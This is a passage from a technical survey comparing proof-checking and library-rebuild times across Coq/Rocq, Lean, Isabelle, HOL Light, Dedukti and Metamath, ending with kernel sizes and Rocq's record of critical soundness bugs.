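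The difference between Dedukti and Lambdapi is more surprising, since Lambdapi takes 12 times as long to check almost the same proofs in the same logic, even with 16 jobs. One difference is that Dedukti's file specifies the type for each use of the equality symbol, which applies to numbers, lists and every other type. Lambdapi's file leaves such types out, which makes it about 15% smaller, but Lambdapi then has to infer them. The two checkers are also different programs, so these times can't show how much of the delay comes from inference, but they fit the earlier observation that a smaller proof can be slower to check.

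### Why Coq is slow on these proofs

If all 32 jobs were busy throughout, Coq 8.20 used about 5.5 hours of processor time on `hol.ml`, around 80 times as much as Dedukti. Nobody seems to have published a profile of that time, but the structure of the files suggests several causes.

Dedukti only rechecks finished proofs, whereas Coq reads source files, which it must elaborate before its kernel can check them. These files require no proof search, but they omit types, as Lambdapi's files do.

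HOL Light's types also fit awkwardly into Coq, because every HOL Light type has at least one element. An axiom that every Coq type has an element would make Coq contradictory, since a false proposition in Coq is a type with no elements. Blanqui therefore translates each HOL Light type into a Coq type packaged with one of its elements. To keep the theorems readable, the files usually mention only the type, and Coq finds the right package. Coq probably has to do this search a great many times in a gigabyte of proofs.

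Coq's kernel then has to check whether expressions match, which is called conversion. Substitutions for variables or types make up 19% of the steps, and for each one the kernel must apply a function before comparing the result with what the next step needs. It sometimes also has to unfold abbreviations to compare two expressions.

Parallel checking adds its own overhead. Hol2dk splits the library into thousands of files (17,040 in the 2024 paper's Lambdapi version), and a Coq process has to load the compiled files that its proof depends on. For a file with a short proof, this loading may take longer than the checking.

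Between the 2024 paper and the Coq 8.20 result, the wall-clock time fell by a factor of three. Doubling the number of jobs could explain at most a factor of two. The other changes included newer software versions and the use of `N`, Coq's binary type of natural numbers, but the documentation does not separate their effects.

However, these times do not show how long Coq would take to check the same theorems if Coq users had proved them. Translation puts the receiving system at a disadvantage, because the proof keeps the methods of the system it came from. A translation of HOL Light's proof of 2 + 2 = 4 has to reproduce every rewriting step, whereas a Coq user would do the addition by conversion. The same applies to any proof in which HOL Light calculates by rewriting. Blanqui replaced HOL Light's definition of addition with Coq's, which makes the theorems usable in Coq, but the proofs still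 do not use Coq's ability to compute.

So 10 minutes 23 seconds is best read as the time Coq takes to check HOL Light's reasoning. Whether Coq could do this at all was in doubt for years. In 2007 Freek Wiedijk worked out how to turn each HOL Light step into a Coq definition, but he was pessimistic that Coq could handle proofs of such size. In 2010 Chantal Keller and Benjamin Werner responded with a different method, which represented a whole HOL Light proof as data inside Coq and checked it with a program they had proved correct in Coq. This method would make better use of Coq's ability to compute, but Blanqui couldn't compare the speeds because Keller and Werner's code no longer ran. Blanqui's results show that Wiedijk's method is practical, provided that the translator simplifies the proofs and Coq checks them in parallel.

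### Multivariate: 91 gigabytes and 21 hours

HOL Light's analysis library, Multivariate, is a much harder test. It covers subjects including topology, integration and complex analysis. The 2024 paper reported 182 million recorded steps for it, about 74 million of them useful. The figures below come from *Export HOL-Light proofs to Dedukti, Lambdapi and Rocq* and were measured with Coq 8.20 on the 128-gigabyte machine.

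| Measure | `hol.ml` | Multivariate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps after simplification | 3 million | 85 million | 28 |
| Recorded proofs | 3 GB | 135 GB | 45 |
| Coq source files | 1 GB | 91 GB | 91 |
| Time to record and simplify | 4 min | 2 h 30 min | 38 |
| Time to translate | 77 s | 69 min | 54 |
| Time for Coq to check | 10 min 23 s | 21 h 14 min | 123 |

Coq takes 85% of the total time for Multivariate, which is about 25 hours. Its checking time grows more than four times as fast as the number of steps, but only about a third faster than the amount of text. Estimating the time from the step count alone would therefore have given a figure that was far too low. The average step in Multivariate takes about 1,070 bytes of Coq source, compared with 330 in `hol.ml`, probably because theorems about vectors and integrals contain longer expressions and more complicated types.

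The recorded proofs alone are larger than the machine's memory, so Hol2dk puts each theorem's proof in its own file, or in several if the proof is very long. A separate small file declares the theorem as an axiom, and other proofs load only that file. Coq therefore never has to hold two theorems' full proofs in memory at once, and it can check thousands of proofs in any order.

Because each proof file treats the theorems it cites as axioms, Coq could accept two files whose theorems cite each other. The translator must therefore avoid circular citations, and a sceptic has to confirm that there are none. HOL Light's step numbers make this easy to check, because a step can use only theorems with lower numbers.

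This checking produced a library that Rocq users can cite. In 2024 it had 448 lemmas, mostly about natural numbers. By January 2026 it had more than 20,000 theorems, according to *The HOL-Light library of Multivariate real analysis in Rocq* (2026). Much of the work was proving that HOL Light's versions of the real numbers and other basic objects are equivalent to Rocq's. Users who install the library don't have to record or translate anything themselves, so the project only has to do the day of computing once for each release.

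### Isabelle/HOL: 73 minutes to prepare, 3 minutes to check

Isabelle's kernel has long been able to record its inferences, as Berghofer's slides showed, but doing so is difficult for large libraries. *Making Isabelle Content Accessible in Knowledge Representation Formats* (2020) mentions early experiments on parts of Main, the central part of Isabelle/HOL, that produced hundreds of megabytes of proof terms as text. The paper expects checking time to be proportional to proof size, and suggests that checking might even be faster than reading the files from disk. It describes memory as the main obstacle, because a single proof could be too large for an ordinary checker to hold.

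*Experiences from Exporting Major Proof Assistant Libraries* (2020) gives two reasons for such large proofs. Isabelle cannot run recursive functions by conversion, so it records every stage of a computation as an equation. Isabelle's users also depend heavily on automated provers. A short command in a script can start a prover that finds a very roundabout proof, and the kernel records all of it.

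A complete export became possible with Isabelle2021-1. In a message to Isabelle users, Blanqui announced a tool that exports every proof in Isabelle/HOL up to `Complex_Main`, the standard starting point for work with real and complex numbers. On his laptop, Isabelle took about 47 minutes to generate the proof terms, and translating them to Dedukti took another 26. The resulting files came to 4.5 gigabytes, and Kontroli, a newer Dedukti checker, verified them in about 3 minutes using seven threads.

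Preparing the files therefore took 24 times as long as checking them. Anyone who receives the files can skip the preparation, so the preparation time matters less if one person exports the library and many people check it. Someone who wants a single independent check of a new Isabelle version needs the full 76 minutes.

In reply to the announcement, Dominique Unruh pointed out that Isabelle adds each definition to the library as an axiom and can define the same name differently for different types. For example, `a` may mean 1 as a natural number and 2 as an integer. If an export simply copies these axioms, checking it does not establish that they are consistent with one another. Metamath's verifiers have a similar gap, which the project closes by checking definitions separately. Unruh was working on his own export to Lean, which splits such a name into several (`a_nat` and `a_int`) so that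 Lean can treat each as a proper definition. He said this was difficult in practice but seemed to work.

### What Kontroli's benchmarks show about large proofs

*Safe, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (Färber, 2022) introduced Kontroli and compared it with Dedukti on five collections of proofs. Färber ran each test ten times on a server with 32 Intel Broadwell processors at 2.2 GHz and 32 gigabytes of memory. Kontroli was faster than Dedukti on all five collections, even on a single thread.

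The Isabelle collection covers the library only as far as its theory of lists, but still takes up 2.5 gigabytes. Kontroli checked it in 306 seconds on one thread and 120 seconds with eight checking threads. Only part of the work ran in parallel. Parsing the file and preparing the proofs took 87 seconds in both cases, almost three-quarters of the total with eight threads, while the remaining work fell from 219 seconds to 33. Parsing also took up much of the time in O'Rear's Metamath verifier.

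Adding threads helped less with HOL Light's proofs. Two threads made the parallel part 1.4 times as fast, and using eight instead of four made no significant difference. Items in the HOL Light file average about 1.1 kilobytes, compared with 21 kilobytes for Isabelle, so a thread has little to do before it needs another item. Kontroli also tracks shared data with reference counts, which it has to update more carefully if several threads may change them at once. This alone made checking the HOL Light file 28% slower.

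Färber tried other uses of parallelism that slowed the program down. Parsing the HOL Light file into a form that could be passed to another thread took 28.4 seconds, but parsing it and sending each item to the other thread took 96.4 seconds. Running parts of a single conversion check in parallel was also slower than running them in order. For text files like these, making the parser faster helps more than making it parallel. Kontroli's parser is 4.5 times as fast as Dedukti's on the Isabelle file, partly because it refers to names in the original text instead of copying them.

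The benchmarks also confirm the earlier concern about memory. About a thousand items in the Isabelle file are each larger than the largest item in the HOL Light file. Memory use rises steeply when several threads work on such items at once, but hardly changes with several threads on the HOL Light file. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021) reports that a verified checker with no sharing managed to check only about 12% of HOL's Main library.

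Two of the five collections contain proofs from automated provers, which resemble machine-written proofs more closely than a human library does. The larger collection has 10,330 files from the prover Zenon Modulo, totaling 15.4 gigabytes. Since the files don't depend on one another, a computer can check many at once without any special design. Checking up to 24 files at a time, Kontroli took 62% as long as Dedukti.

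### Making Isabelle's records smaller

Isabelle's developers have since worked on how it records proofs. Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's main developer, defines a new format for types, expressions and proofs in *Pure/zterm.ML* (Makarius, 2024), which he describes as a "tight representation".

The source code shows where the savings should come from. Most constants in a proof need at most one type argument, so the format has compact forms for zero and one and uses a list only when there are more. Function types, which are common, also have their own form. When an operation leaves part of an expression unchanged, the code reuses that part instead of copying it, so the old and new expressions share it in memory. Before comparing two expressions in detail, the code checks whether they are the same object in memory. The code contains no measurements, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

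Carneiro had proposed a more radical change in August 2020, in a message that Makarius (2020) answers in *Debugging help*. Isabelle would keep a "proof trace" that points to data already in memory, instead of building a full proof term at each inference. A later pass would merge duplicates and write the result to disk. Carneiro expected recording to add little enough overhead to leave on by default, but he had yet to test this and warned that memory use might rise because Isabelle could no longer discard old data. Hol2dk avoids this memory problem by writing each step to disk immediately.

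In *System option "record_theories"*, Makarius (June 2025) announced an Isabelle option that saves the intermediate commands and results of each theory. The option makes Isabelle's saved memory images about five times as large, even though it records much coarser information than the proofs' individual inferences.

### OpenTheory and the route to Metamath

HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL have similar logics, and OpenTheory is a file format for exchanging proofs between such systems. An OpenTheory file is a list of commands for a stack machine, much like a compressed Metamath proof. The machine also has a dictionary, where a proof can save an expression or theorem and fetch it later, so the format preserves sharing. A program reading the file never has to run a tactic.

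*Conversion of HOL Light proofs into Metamath* (Carneiro, 2014) describes an algorithm for this conversion that starts from OpenTheory. The algorithm translates a proof first into a Metamath version of higher-order logic, and then into set theory, where types become sets and functions become sets of ordered pairs.

Converting a proof to Metamath spells out work that HOL Light's kernel does in a single step. To replace x with 2 in a long formula, HOL Light makes one call to `INST`, which goes through the whole formula. Metamath can substitute for the variables of an earlier theorem, but has no built-in operation for replacing a variable inside a formula of higher-order logic. The converted proof therefore assumes x = 2 and shows, part by part, that the old and new formulas are equal. A part that doesn't contain x takes one short argument, but every part that does needs further steps. Substitutions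 for variables make up 17% of the simplified steps in `hol.ml`, so this expansion would affect much of the library.

Renaming a bound variable is another example. OpenTheory's rules treat the two versions of an expression as equal, while Metamath requires a proof that they are equal. Carneiro's Metamath version has 23 axioms and rules compared with OpenTheory's 14, but each of the 23 is simpler to apply. The proofs would be longer because Metamath's verifier only substitutes and compares. Carneiro presented the algorithm as a plan for a future program, so there is no checking time to compare with those for Dedukti and Coq.

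### Moving proofs out of Rocq and Lean

HOL Light's logic can be expressed in Rocq with a few added axioms. Moving proofs from Rocq or Lean to a simpler checker is harder, because the checker has to reproduce their conversion, the computation that tests whether two terms are equal by definition. In Metamath, every step behind a single `rfl` would need to be written out. Dedukti is a more natural target, since its rewrite rules can carry out such computations during checking.

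Translators from Coq, Matita and Agda to Dedukti exist, as Blanqui notes, but there is little evidence from them about speed on large libraries. Färber could not include Coq proofs in his benchmarks because their translation needs a more powerful kind of rewrite rule, which he had left out of Kontroli to keep its kernel small. His closest test is a proof of Fermat's little theorem from Matita, a system whose logic is close to Coq's. The proof is 2 megabytes, about a thousandth of the size of the HOL Light collection.

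## Rebuilding libraries from source, and rechecking Rocq's compiled files

Moving proofs to another system is specialist work. Maintainers of large libraries mostly verify them by rerunning the proof scripts, often several times a day. Isabelle has no other routine way to verify a library. Maintainers of Lean and Rocq libraries can recheck stored proofs, but they also rebuild to find scripts that a change has broken.

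### Why an ordinary Isabelle recheck is a rebuild

Isabelle groups source files into sessions. At the end of each session, it can save a memory image, called a heap image, for later sessions to load. Huch and Wenzel (2024) report in *Distributed Parallel Build for the Isabelle Archive of Formal Proofs* that the image for HOL is about 200 megabytes, or 50 when compressed. Some images approach a gigabyte.

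As in HOL Light, the theorems in an Isabelle image normally carry no record of how the kernel derived them, so anyone who doubts the image has to run the scripts again. Isabelle can record its inferences, but in Blanqui's export, recording and translating them took far longer than checking the result.

Heap images also cause repeated work within a single build. An image can extend only one earlier image, whereas a Lean or Rocq file can import any number of compiled files. An article that needs both the analysis library and the algebra library can load one of them as an image, but may have to process the other's source files again, including the proofs. Huch and Wenzel put this repeated work at a factor of about 1.75 across the Archive of Formal Proofs. They considered skipping the proofs in theories that another session already covers, but this could speed up the build by at most the same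 factor, so they spread the build over several machines instead.

### Build times for the Archive of Formal Proofs

Isabelle's developers repair the articles in the Archive of Formal Proofs that their changes break, so they need to see the effects of a change quickly. Traditionally, they will wait at most 45 minutes at the computer while doing something else. Wenzel (2019) calls this limit the "Paris commuter's constant" in *Isabelle technology for the Archive of Formal Proofs with application to MMT*. In 2019 the Archive had 473 articles, and one large server could build nearly all of it in a little over an hour. By 2024 it had about 830 articles and 4.4 million lines, and a build on one high-end server took four to eight hours.

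The table shows the times before and after Huch and Wenzel distributed the work. Maintainers label a session "slow" if it takes about an hour of processor time and "very slow" if it takes many hours, and they test both groups less often.

| Date | What was built | Machines | Elapsed time | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Isabelle's own library and the Archive, without very slow sessions | 1 server | 1 h 14 min | 42 h 11 min |
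| March 2024 | whole Archive | 14, mixed | 2 h 8 min | 87 h 35 min |
| June 2024 | Archive without slow or very slow sessions | 8 | 42 min | 37 h 23 min |
| June 2024 | Archive without very slow sessions | 8 | 49 min | 45 h 52 min |
| June 2024 | whole Archive | 8 | 2 h 7 min | 50 h 53 min |
| 2025 | Archive without very slow sessions | 8 | 45 min | not given |

The eight machines used in June 2024 had Intel i9-12900K or i9-13900K processors, which are fast desktop models. The March cluster had four of these and ten slower slices of server processors. Huch (2024) posted its times in *20 years of AFP*, on the Archive's twentieth birthday. The latest figure comes from Eberl's slides, *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, which describe an Archive of 929 articles.

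Without Isabelle's own library and the very slow sessions, building the Archive took 37 h 51 min of processor time in 2019 and 45 h 52 min in June 2024. The time rose by 21% while the amount of text roughly doubled. Faster processors probably explain much of why the time grew more slowly than the text. In *The Isabelle Community Benchmark*, Huch and Bode (2022) collected build times for one session, HOL-Analysis, from users with 54 different processors. With various settings, the times ranged from 107 seconds to over 11 hours, so a build time is almost useless for judging a library unless the hardware is also given.

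### Mathlib from source

Lean can also rebuild its whole library, and several people have timed it.

| Date | Machine | Elapsed time | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | desktop, Intel i9-12900K | 28 min | not given |
| April 2025 | Amazon cloud server, 16 cores | 30 min 17 s | not given |
| April 2025 | Amazon cloud server, 96 cores | 11 min 38 s | not given |
| April 2026 | AMD EPYC 9455 | 9 min 30 s | about 3.6 h |
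| September 2026 | AMD EPYC 9V45, limited to 16 processors | 35 min 50 s | 9.0 h |

The 2024 time is from Huch (2024), in the forum thread *Building lean/mathlib*, and the 2025 times are from Limperg (2025), in *Better Mathlib build scaling on v4.19.0-rc2*. Ullrich (2026), in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*, gives the April 2026 time and an average load of 23 cores, and the 3.6 hours are calculated from these two figures. The September measurement is the best documented. Its source, *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026), is a paper whose text is mostly AI-written, and it reports a clean build with all external dependencies prepared beforehand. Memory use peaked at 7.0 gigabytes, less than the official checker needs to recheck the export file.

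The two 2026 builds differ by a factor of 2.5 in processor time. The library's growth cannot explain this, since mathlib's line count grew by only about a quarter between August 2025 and September 2026. Ilin's build ran on a virtual machine with other tasks in the background. Cloud companies often count half a physical core as one processor, which would inflate the total. How much each of these contributed is unclear.

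Rebuilding takes much longer than rechecking, whichever build time is used. Ilin's 9.0 hours is about 16 times the official checker's 33.7 minutes in the Kernel Arena, and over 500 times nano-lean's 63 seconds. Ullrich's 3.6 hours is about 6 times the first and 200 times the second. These ratios are approximate because the Arena calculates its times from instruction counts. In the HOL Light result in the previous section, by contrast, running the scripts was quicker than having Dedukti reread the proofs.

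There seems to be no recent total for the size of the .olean files that a rebuild produces, but the export file allows a rough estimate. Lean stores a function applied to an argument in 32 bytes in an .olean file. At that rate, the export's 112.1 million records would take about 3.6 gigabytes. The real total is probably larger, because .olean files also hold data for tactics, and an expression that occurs in several files is stored in each.

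Ilin built two other libraries from source on the same machine. Lean Pool is an archive of 211 finished projects that AI agents maintain, 102 of them written by AI and 39 by AI and people together. Tau Ceti is a library that AI systems write from human plans. Building took 14.5 milliseconds of processor time per source line for the version of mathlib that Lean Pool uses, 15.9 for Lean Pool and 17.6 for Tau Ceti. AI-written Lean therefore does not seem to take much more processor time per line to rebuild than Lean written by people.

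The same calculation for the whole Archive of Formal Proofs in June 2024 gives 42 milliseconds a line, or about 24 without the repeated theories. Each line of Isabelle may require more computation, since its users rely heavily on automated provers, and the machines differed. Still, Isabelle and Lean differ by a factor of two or three, which is far smaller than the gap between rebuilding and rechecking.

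### What Rocq's compiled files hold

Rocq compiles each .v source file to a .vo file. According to the Rocq Prover documentation, other files can load only the compiled version, so a project has to compile its files in dependency order. A .vo file contains definitions, proof objects, notations and hints for tactics. When another file loads a .vo file, Rocq accepts its proofs without rechecking them.

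According to the Rocq Prover manual, the separate checker rocqchk (coqchk before Coq was renamed Rocq) validates compiled libraries. It reads a .vo file and the files it depends on, then type-checks every definition and proof object from the beginning, without running proof scripts or loading tactics. A separate check is useful because Rocq plug-ins run in the same process as the kernel, where faulty or malicious code could change what ends up in the .vo file. Users can also have rocqchk list the axioms behind a library, or mark some libraries as trusted and check only the rest. It ignores notations, so a library that gives a familiar symbol a misleading meaning still passes. Lean4checker does much the same for Lean's .olean files.

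No rocqchk times or .vo file sizes seem to be available for the standard library, Mathematical Components or the Feit–Thompson theorem, which Rocq users call the odd order theorem. *Performance experiments*, an undated page on the Rocq project's wiki that compares an experimental version of Coq with a baseline, gives compile times for some of the same code.

| Package | Baseline | Experimental version |
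|---|---|---|
| odd order theorem | 1,427 s | 2,879 s |
| solvable groups, from Mathematical Components | 202 s | 231 s |

These are probably seconds of processor time, because the counts listed beside them come to about 2.8 billion a second, a typical clock rate for a server. Compiling the package on solvable groups appears to have needed about 840 megabytes of memory. The experiment doubled the compile time for one package and added only 15% to the other without changing the proofs, so compile time depends on the version of the system as well as on the library.

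Rechecking should take less time than compiling, because rocqchk repeats the kernel's work but not the tactics'. If the ratio were the same as for mathlib and Lean's official checker, rocqchk would need between one and a half and four minutes for the odd order theorem. This is only a guess, because the ratio depends on how much of the original time was spent on search and how much on conversion. Rocq's proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, has the kernel run a program on hundreds of map configurations, and rocqchk must run it again.

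### How a short script can hide a long search

You can't tell from a script how long it will take to run. Huch and Wenzel found an extreme case in the Archive, a theory called Lorenz_C1, where a three-line command takes about 50 hours of processor time on average test hardware. The command looks harmless, since it only applies a general theory to a particular case. The 50-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the totals for June 2024, when all the very slow sessions together added only about 5 hours. Either that build left the theory out or the eight machines were far faster than average.

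Search time can also grow much faster than the size of the problem. In *10 Years of Superlinear Slowness in Coq*, Gross and Erbsen describe a Coq program that runs inside the proof system and generates C code for arithmetic on very large numbers. It took about 14 seconds for numbers that filled two machine words. They never managed to compile their largest example, with 17 words, but estimated from about a hundred smaller cases that it would take over four million years.

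Every rebuild repeats such a search, but checking a stored proof object does not. Suppose ten people each want to verify the same version of mathlib. Ten rebuilds on Ilin's machine would take 90 hours of processor time. If one person rebuilt the library and all ten ran the official checker on the result, the total would be under 15 hours, not counting the export. With nano-lean, the ten rechecks would add about ten minutes to the 9 hours for the single rebuild.

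The saving lasts only while the library stays the same. If a maintainer generalises a definition, proof objects that mention the old version may no longer be valid, and someone has to run the scripts again to produce new ones. Automation helps here because a tactic that searches may find a different proof without any help. Baanen and colleagues describe how mathlib authors choose between `simp`, which draws on a large default collection of facts, and `simp only`, which uses a short list that the author supplies. The short list reduces the search, but someone may have to update it whenever the collection changes. Lean 4 finds relevant facts faster than Lean 3 did, so plain `simp` is now often the better choice. In a mathlib build, Lean spends about 14% of its time on `simp` and 7% on other tactics.

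Scripts still break often. Ilin lists six upgrades of Lean Pool to new versions of Lean and mathlib. The upgrade that broke the fewest projects stopped 3 of 148 from compiling, while the most recent stopped 97 of 191. AI agents made the repairs. Rocq projects have similar trouble. Huch and Wenzel cite a study by Reichel and colleagues, who tried to rebuild past versions of open-source Coq projects and could not build 68% of them without problems. A rebuild can therefore fail even when the mathematics is right, so relying on scripts requires repair work as well as processor time.

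Shortening scripts does little to reduce that processor time. Ilin rebuilt Lean Pool before and after five sets of changes, once each.

| Change | Lines removed | Build time before | Build time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler proof searches | 511 | 5.30 min | 5.25 min |
| Compression of the whole library | 45,217 | 16.11 min | 15.59 min |
| Shorter proofs from a contributor | 12,515 | 21.83 min | 23.01 min |
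| Simpler certificates for computations | 513 | 30.22 min | 29.13 min |
| Cheaper elaboration | 54,965 | 28.46 min | 26.82 min |

Removing 513 well-chosen lines saved the same percentage of time as removing 45,217 lines across the library. The contributor's shorter proofs made the build 5% slower. Each version was run only once, so differences of a few per cent could be partly noise, but changes to single projects give a clearer result. In a project on quantum information, a change that removed only 32 lines cut the compile time from 142 to 86 seconds. Another project compiled 21% faster although its source grew by 31 lines.

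A change far away in the library can also slow a script down. In *Slowdown of AFP/SC_DOM_Components due to changes in "code-only operations"* (July 2025), Makarius traced one Archive session's slowdown to a reorganisation of Isabelle's library on 12 June. He found it by bisection, rebuilding versions between a fast one and a slow one until only one change remained. To make such cases easier to find, Larry Paulson, who created Isabelle, asks in *Time limiting apply and by commands* (2026) for an option that makes a proof step fail if it runs too long. Some developers had objected to an earlier proposal because the outcome would depend on the machine. Paulson replied that he did not mean the limits to stay in finished work.

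### Paying less for a rebuild

The simplest way to avoid rebuilding a library is to download it already compiled. Carneiro explained in Huch's thread that building mathlib takes too much computation for most users, so they fetch .olean files that the project's own servers have compiled. These users rely on the servers to have run the kernel properly, but they can run lean4checker on the files afterwards without repeating any proof search. Isabelle's distributed build also saves finished work, keeping compressed heap images in a database so that each machine can fetch the ones it needs. The images contain no proofs, so whoever loads them must trust the machine that made them.

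Maintainers who have to rebuild can use more cores. In April 2025, Limperg timed builds of mathlib on Amazon servers of the same type, using the Lean release current at the time and the next one, which could work on several proofs in a file at once. Later theorems need only the statement of an earlier one, so Lean can start on them before the earlier proof is finished. The last column shows the newer version's build time multiplied by the number of cores, which is roughly what a cloud company charges for.

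| Cores | Lean 4.18 | Lean 4.19, test version | Core-hours, Lean 4.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 min 15 s | 30 min 17 s | 8.1 |
| 32 | 19 min 36 s | 17 min 58 s | 9.6 |
| 64 | 16 min 1 s | 12 min 49 s | 13.7 |
| 96 | not measured | 11 min 38 s | 18.6 |
| 192 | not measured | 12 min 51 s | 41.1 |

The new version cut the build time by a fifth on 64 cores but made no difference on 16, because those cores were already busy. Going from 16 to 96 cores cuts the build time by 62% but more than doubles the cost. Beyond 96 cores, the build gets slower again.

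Within a single session, Isabelle stops gaining from extra threads sooner. Huch and Wenzel report that HOL-Analysis runs fastest with 8 to 16 threads, depending on the processor, and slows down with more. Some sessions can hardly use two. In 2017 timings on the Isabelle developers' mailing list, *isabelle build timing*, a session from the proof of the Kepler conjecture took 4 h 52 min and kept only 1.5 cores busy on average. Because of sessions like this, the whole Archive still needs about two hours on eight machines, while the Archive without them needs 49 minutes.

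Huch and Wenzel also tested a scheduler that uses earlier builds to predict how long each session will take, then assigns sessions to machines and chooses how many threads each should use. On the 14 mixed machines of March 2024, it reduced the time for the whole Archive from 5 h 5 min to 2 h 8 min, mainly because it kept important sessions off the slow machines. On the eight fast machines, it reduced the time for the Archive without slow sessions only from 42 minutes to 36, and processor time rose from 37 to 65 hours because it used more threads per session. Developers get their results sooner, but the build costs more for anyone billed by processor time.

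Cluster builds may also have to wait in a queue. *Isabelle as Systems Platform* (2024) describes a build manager that allows only one cluster build at a time, though it can run any number of single-machine builds alongside it. Developers avoid some of the waiting with partial builds, which run only the sessions that a change could affect.

Celik, Palmskog and Gligoric, whose work Huch and Wenzel summarise, built tools for Coq that track which theorems and definitions each proof depends on, then recheck only the proofs that a change affects. This works well for edits to a lemma, but when someone changes a tactic, the recorded dependencies don't show which proofs would now fail, so a full rebuild is the safe choice.

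Lean's module system is designed to make the same saving with a simpler rule. Previously, any change to a file forced Lean to rebuild every file that imported it, directly or indirectly. Under the module system, each file separates public from private content. Proofs are always private, and so are the bodies of definitions unless the author exposes them. If someone shortens the proof of a lemma that thousands of files use, the lemma's statement stays the same, so Lean recompiles only the file containing it.

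Ullrich reports that by April 2026, 64% of mathlib's compiled data was private and importing the whole library took 48% less memory than before. Lean's developers planned to let users download only the parts they need. They were also extending the build tool's cache so that it could reuse a compiled file even after a change further back in the chain of imports. The module system required no change to the kernel. A clean rebuild still takes about as much work as before, because a sceptic who starts from nothing has to run every script once.

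## Kernel size, kernel bugs and the price of a verified checker

A rebuild or a recheck is only as reliable as the kernel or external checker that does it. Metamath and HOL Light rely on very small programs that a sceptic can read in full, but their proofs are longer or need more inferences. Rocq's and Lean's kernels do more computation during checking, so their proofs can omit more steps. The argument for a small checker is that it has fewer places for a soundness bug, a fault that lets the system accept a false theorem. Line counts and bug records allow a rough test of that claim.

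### Counting lines

A fair count of a kernel's size would include every source line needed to accept or reject a proof, except blank lines and comments. By the figures usually quoted, a small Metamath verifier has about 300 such lines and HOL Light's kernel about 400. The larger systems are harder to count. *Isabelle's Metalogic* gives about 2,500 lines for Isabelle's theorem type alone, and notes that the kernel around it has no clear boundary. The nearest figure for Rocq is the 234,429 lines of OCaml in the whole Coq 8.20 source package, given on Debian's page for *critical-bugs.md*, Coq's list of its worst bugs. That figure is far too high for the kernel, which is only one part of the package.

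| System | Code counted | Lines | Code left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath | a whole small verifier | about 300 | checks on definitions |
| HOL Light | the kernel | about 400 | parser and printer |
| Isabelle | the theorem type only | about 2,500 | types, expressions, unification, parser and printer |
| Rocq | all OCaml code in Coq 8.20 | 234,429 | the C code of its fast evaluator |

The Metamath figure includes the code that reads the file, because a Metamath verifier has to start from text, while the HOL Light figure leaves such code out because its theorems are already in memory. None of the figures includes the compiler, the operating system or the runtime (the code that manages memory and other basics while a program runs).

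No comparable count seems to be available for Lean's C++ kernel, but its test for whether two expressions are equal by definition suggests how much more it does than HOL Light's. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro 2024) lists about ten stages in this test. The kernel first tries quick checks, such as whether the two expressions are the same object in memory. It then simplifies both a little and checks whether they are two proofs of the same proposition. If both apply the same function, it compares the arguments. If that fails, it chooses which definition to unfold by counting the layers of other definitions beneath each, and tries again. Near the end it tries special rules for structures, such as treating a pair as equal to the pair of its two parts. In HOL Light, `TRANS` only has to confirm that two expressions are the same up to the names of bound variables.

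Two faults outside Lean's kernel show why the omitted code matters, since reviewing the kernel would have found neither. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 showing check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts substrings, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The company came across it while using the AI model GPT-5.6 to review code. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing (testing with generated inputs) a version of the compression library zlib that someone had proved correct in Lean. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.

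### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Rocq has the best public record of its critical bugs. Its developers list those found since version 8.0, with the affected versions, who found each bug and an estimate of the risk. The list released with Coq 8.20 in 2024 has 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones. The table groups the fixed bugs by the part of the system at fault.

| Part | Fixed bugs | Purpose of the part |
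|---|---|---|
| Conversion machines | 19 | evaluate expressions quickly during conversion |
| Universes | 7 | stop a type from containing itself, even indirectly |
| Typing rules | 6 | infer types and restrict recursive functions |
| Library axioms | 6 | add assumptions, which clashed with the logic or with its evaluators |
| Modules | 5 | package definitions for reuse with different parameters |
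| Primitive projections | 3 | extract the fields of a record |
| Other | 3 | side effects, unsafe settings and the loading of .vo files |

The conversion machines, which exist only for speed, account for 39% of the fixed bugs. Several of these bugs were in arithmetic on 32-bit computers, others were buffer overflows, and one allowed two different Coq names to be translated to the same OCaml name. Metamath and HOL Light have no counterpart to these machines or to universes. Most of the listed bugs therefore involve features that smaller kernels lack, which is the best evidence here for keeping kernels simple.

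Bugs can also survive for years in a widely used system. One change to Coq on 23 May 2006 introduced at least two of the listed bugs. Herbelin fixed one in October 2011, and Dénès found and fixed another in January 2014.

Many of the bugs are hard to trigger by accident. Some need a deliberately altered .vo file or a malicious plug-in, and the developers rate their risk as low. A more worrying bug left some universe constraints out of Coq's compiled files. Tassi found it while running the separate checker, then called coqchk, on the Mathematical Components library. According to the list, someone could have exploited the bug by mistake, but the library still passed checking after the fix.

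More bugs have been found since. A proof assistant like Rocq has to reject recursive functions that never finish, because such a function could be used to prove anything. The kernel's guard checker does this. The Rocq changelog lists a fix to it in version 9.1. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint Passed as a Higher-Order* describes another error, which was in every version before 9.2.0, and credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding it. They also found an error dating from version 8.20, which a second VulnCheck advisory describes.

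In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) reported another guard-checker bug, still present in version 9.2.0, in which the kernel relied on information about a type that an earlier step had made out of date. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) describes a universe-checking bug in the same version. After a setting switched off universe checking temporarily, the check stayed partly off, although Rocq's own status command reported that it was on. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) shows that the Linux distribution Fedora closed this case in October with an update to Rocq 9.3.0.

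### The records of the other systems

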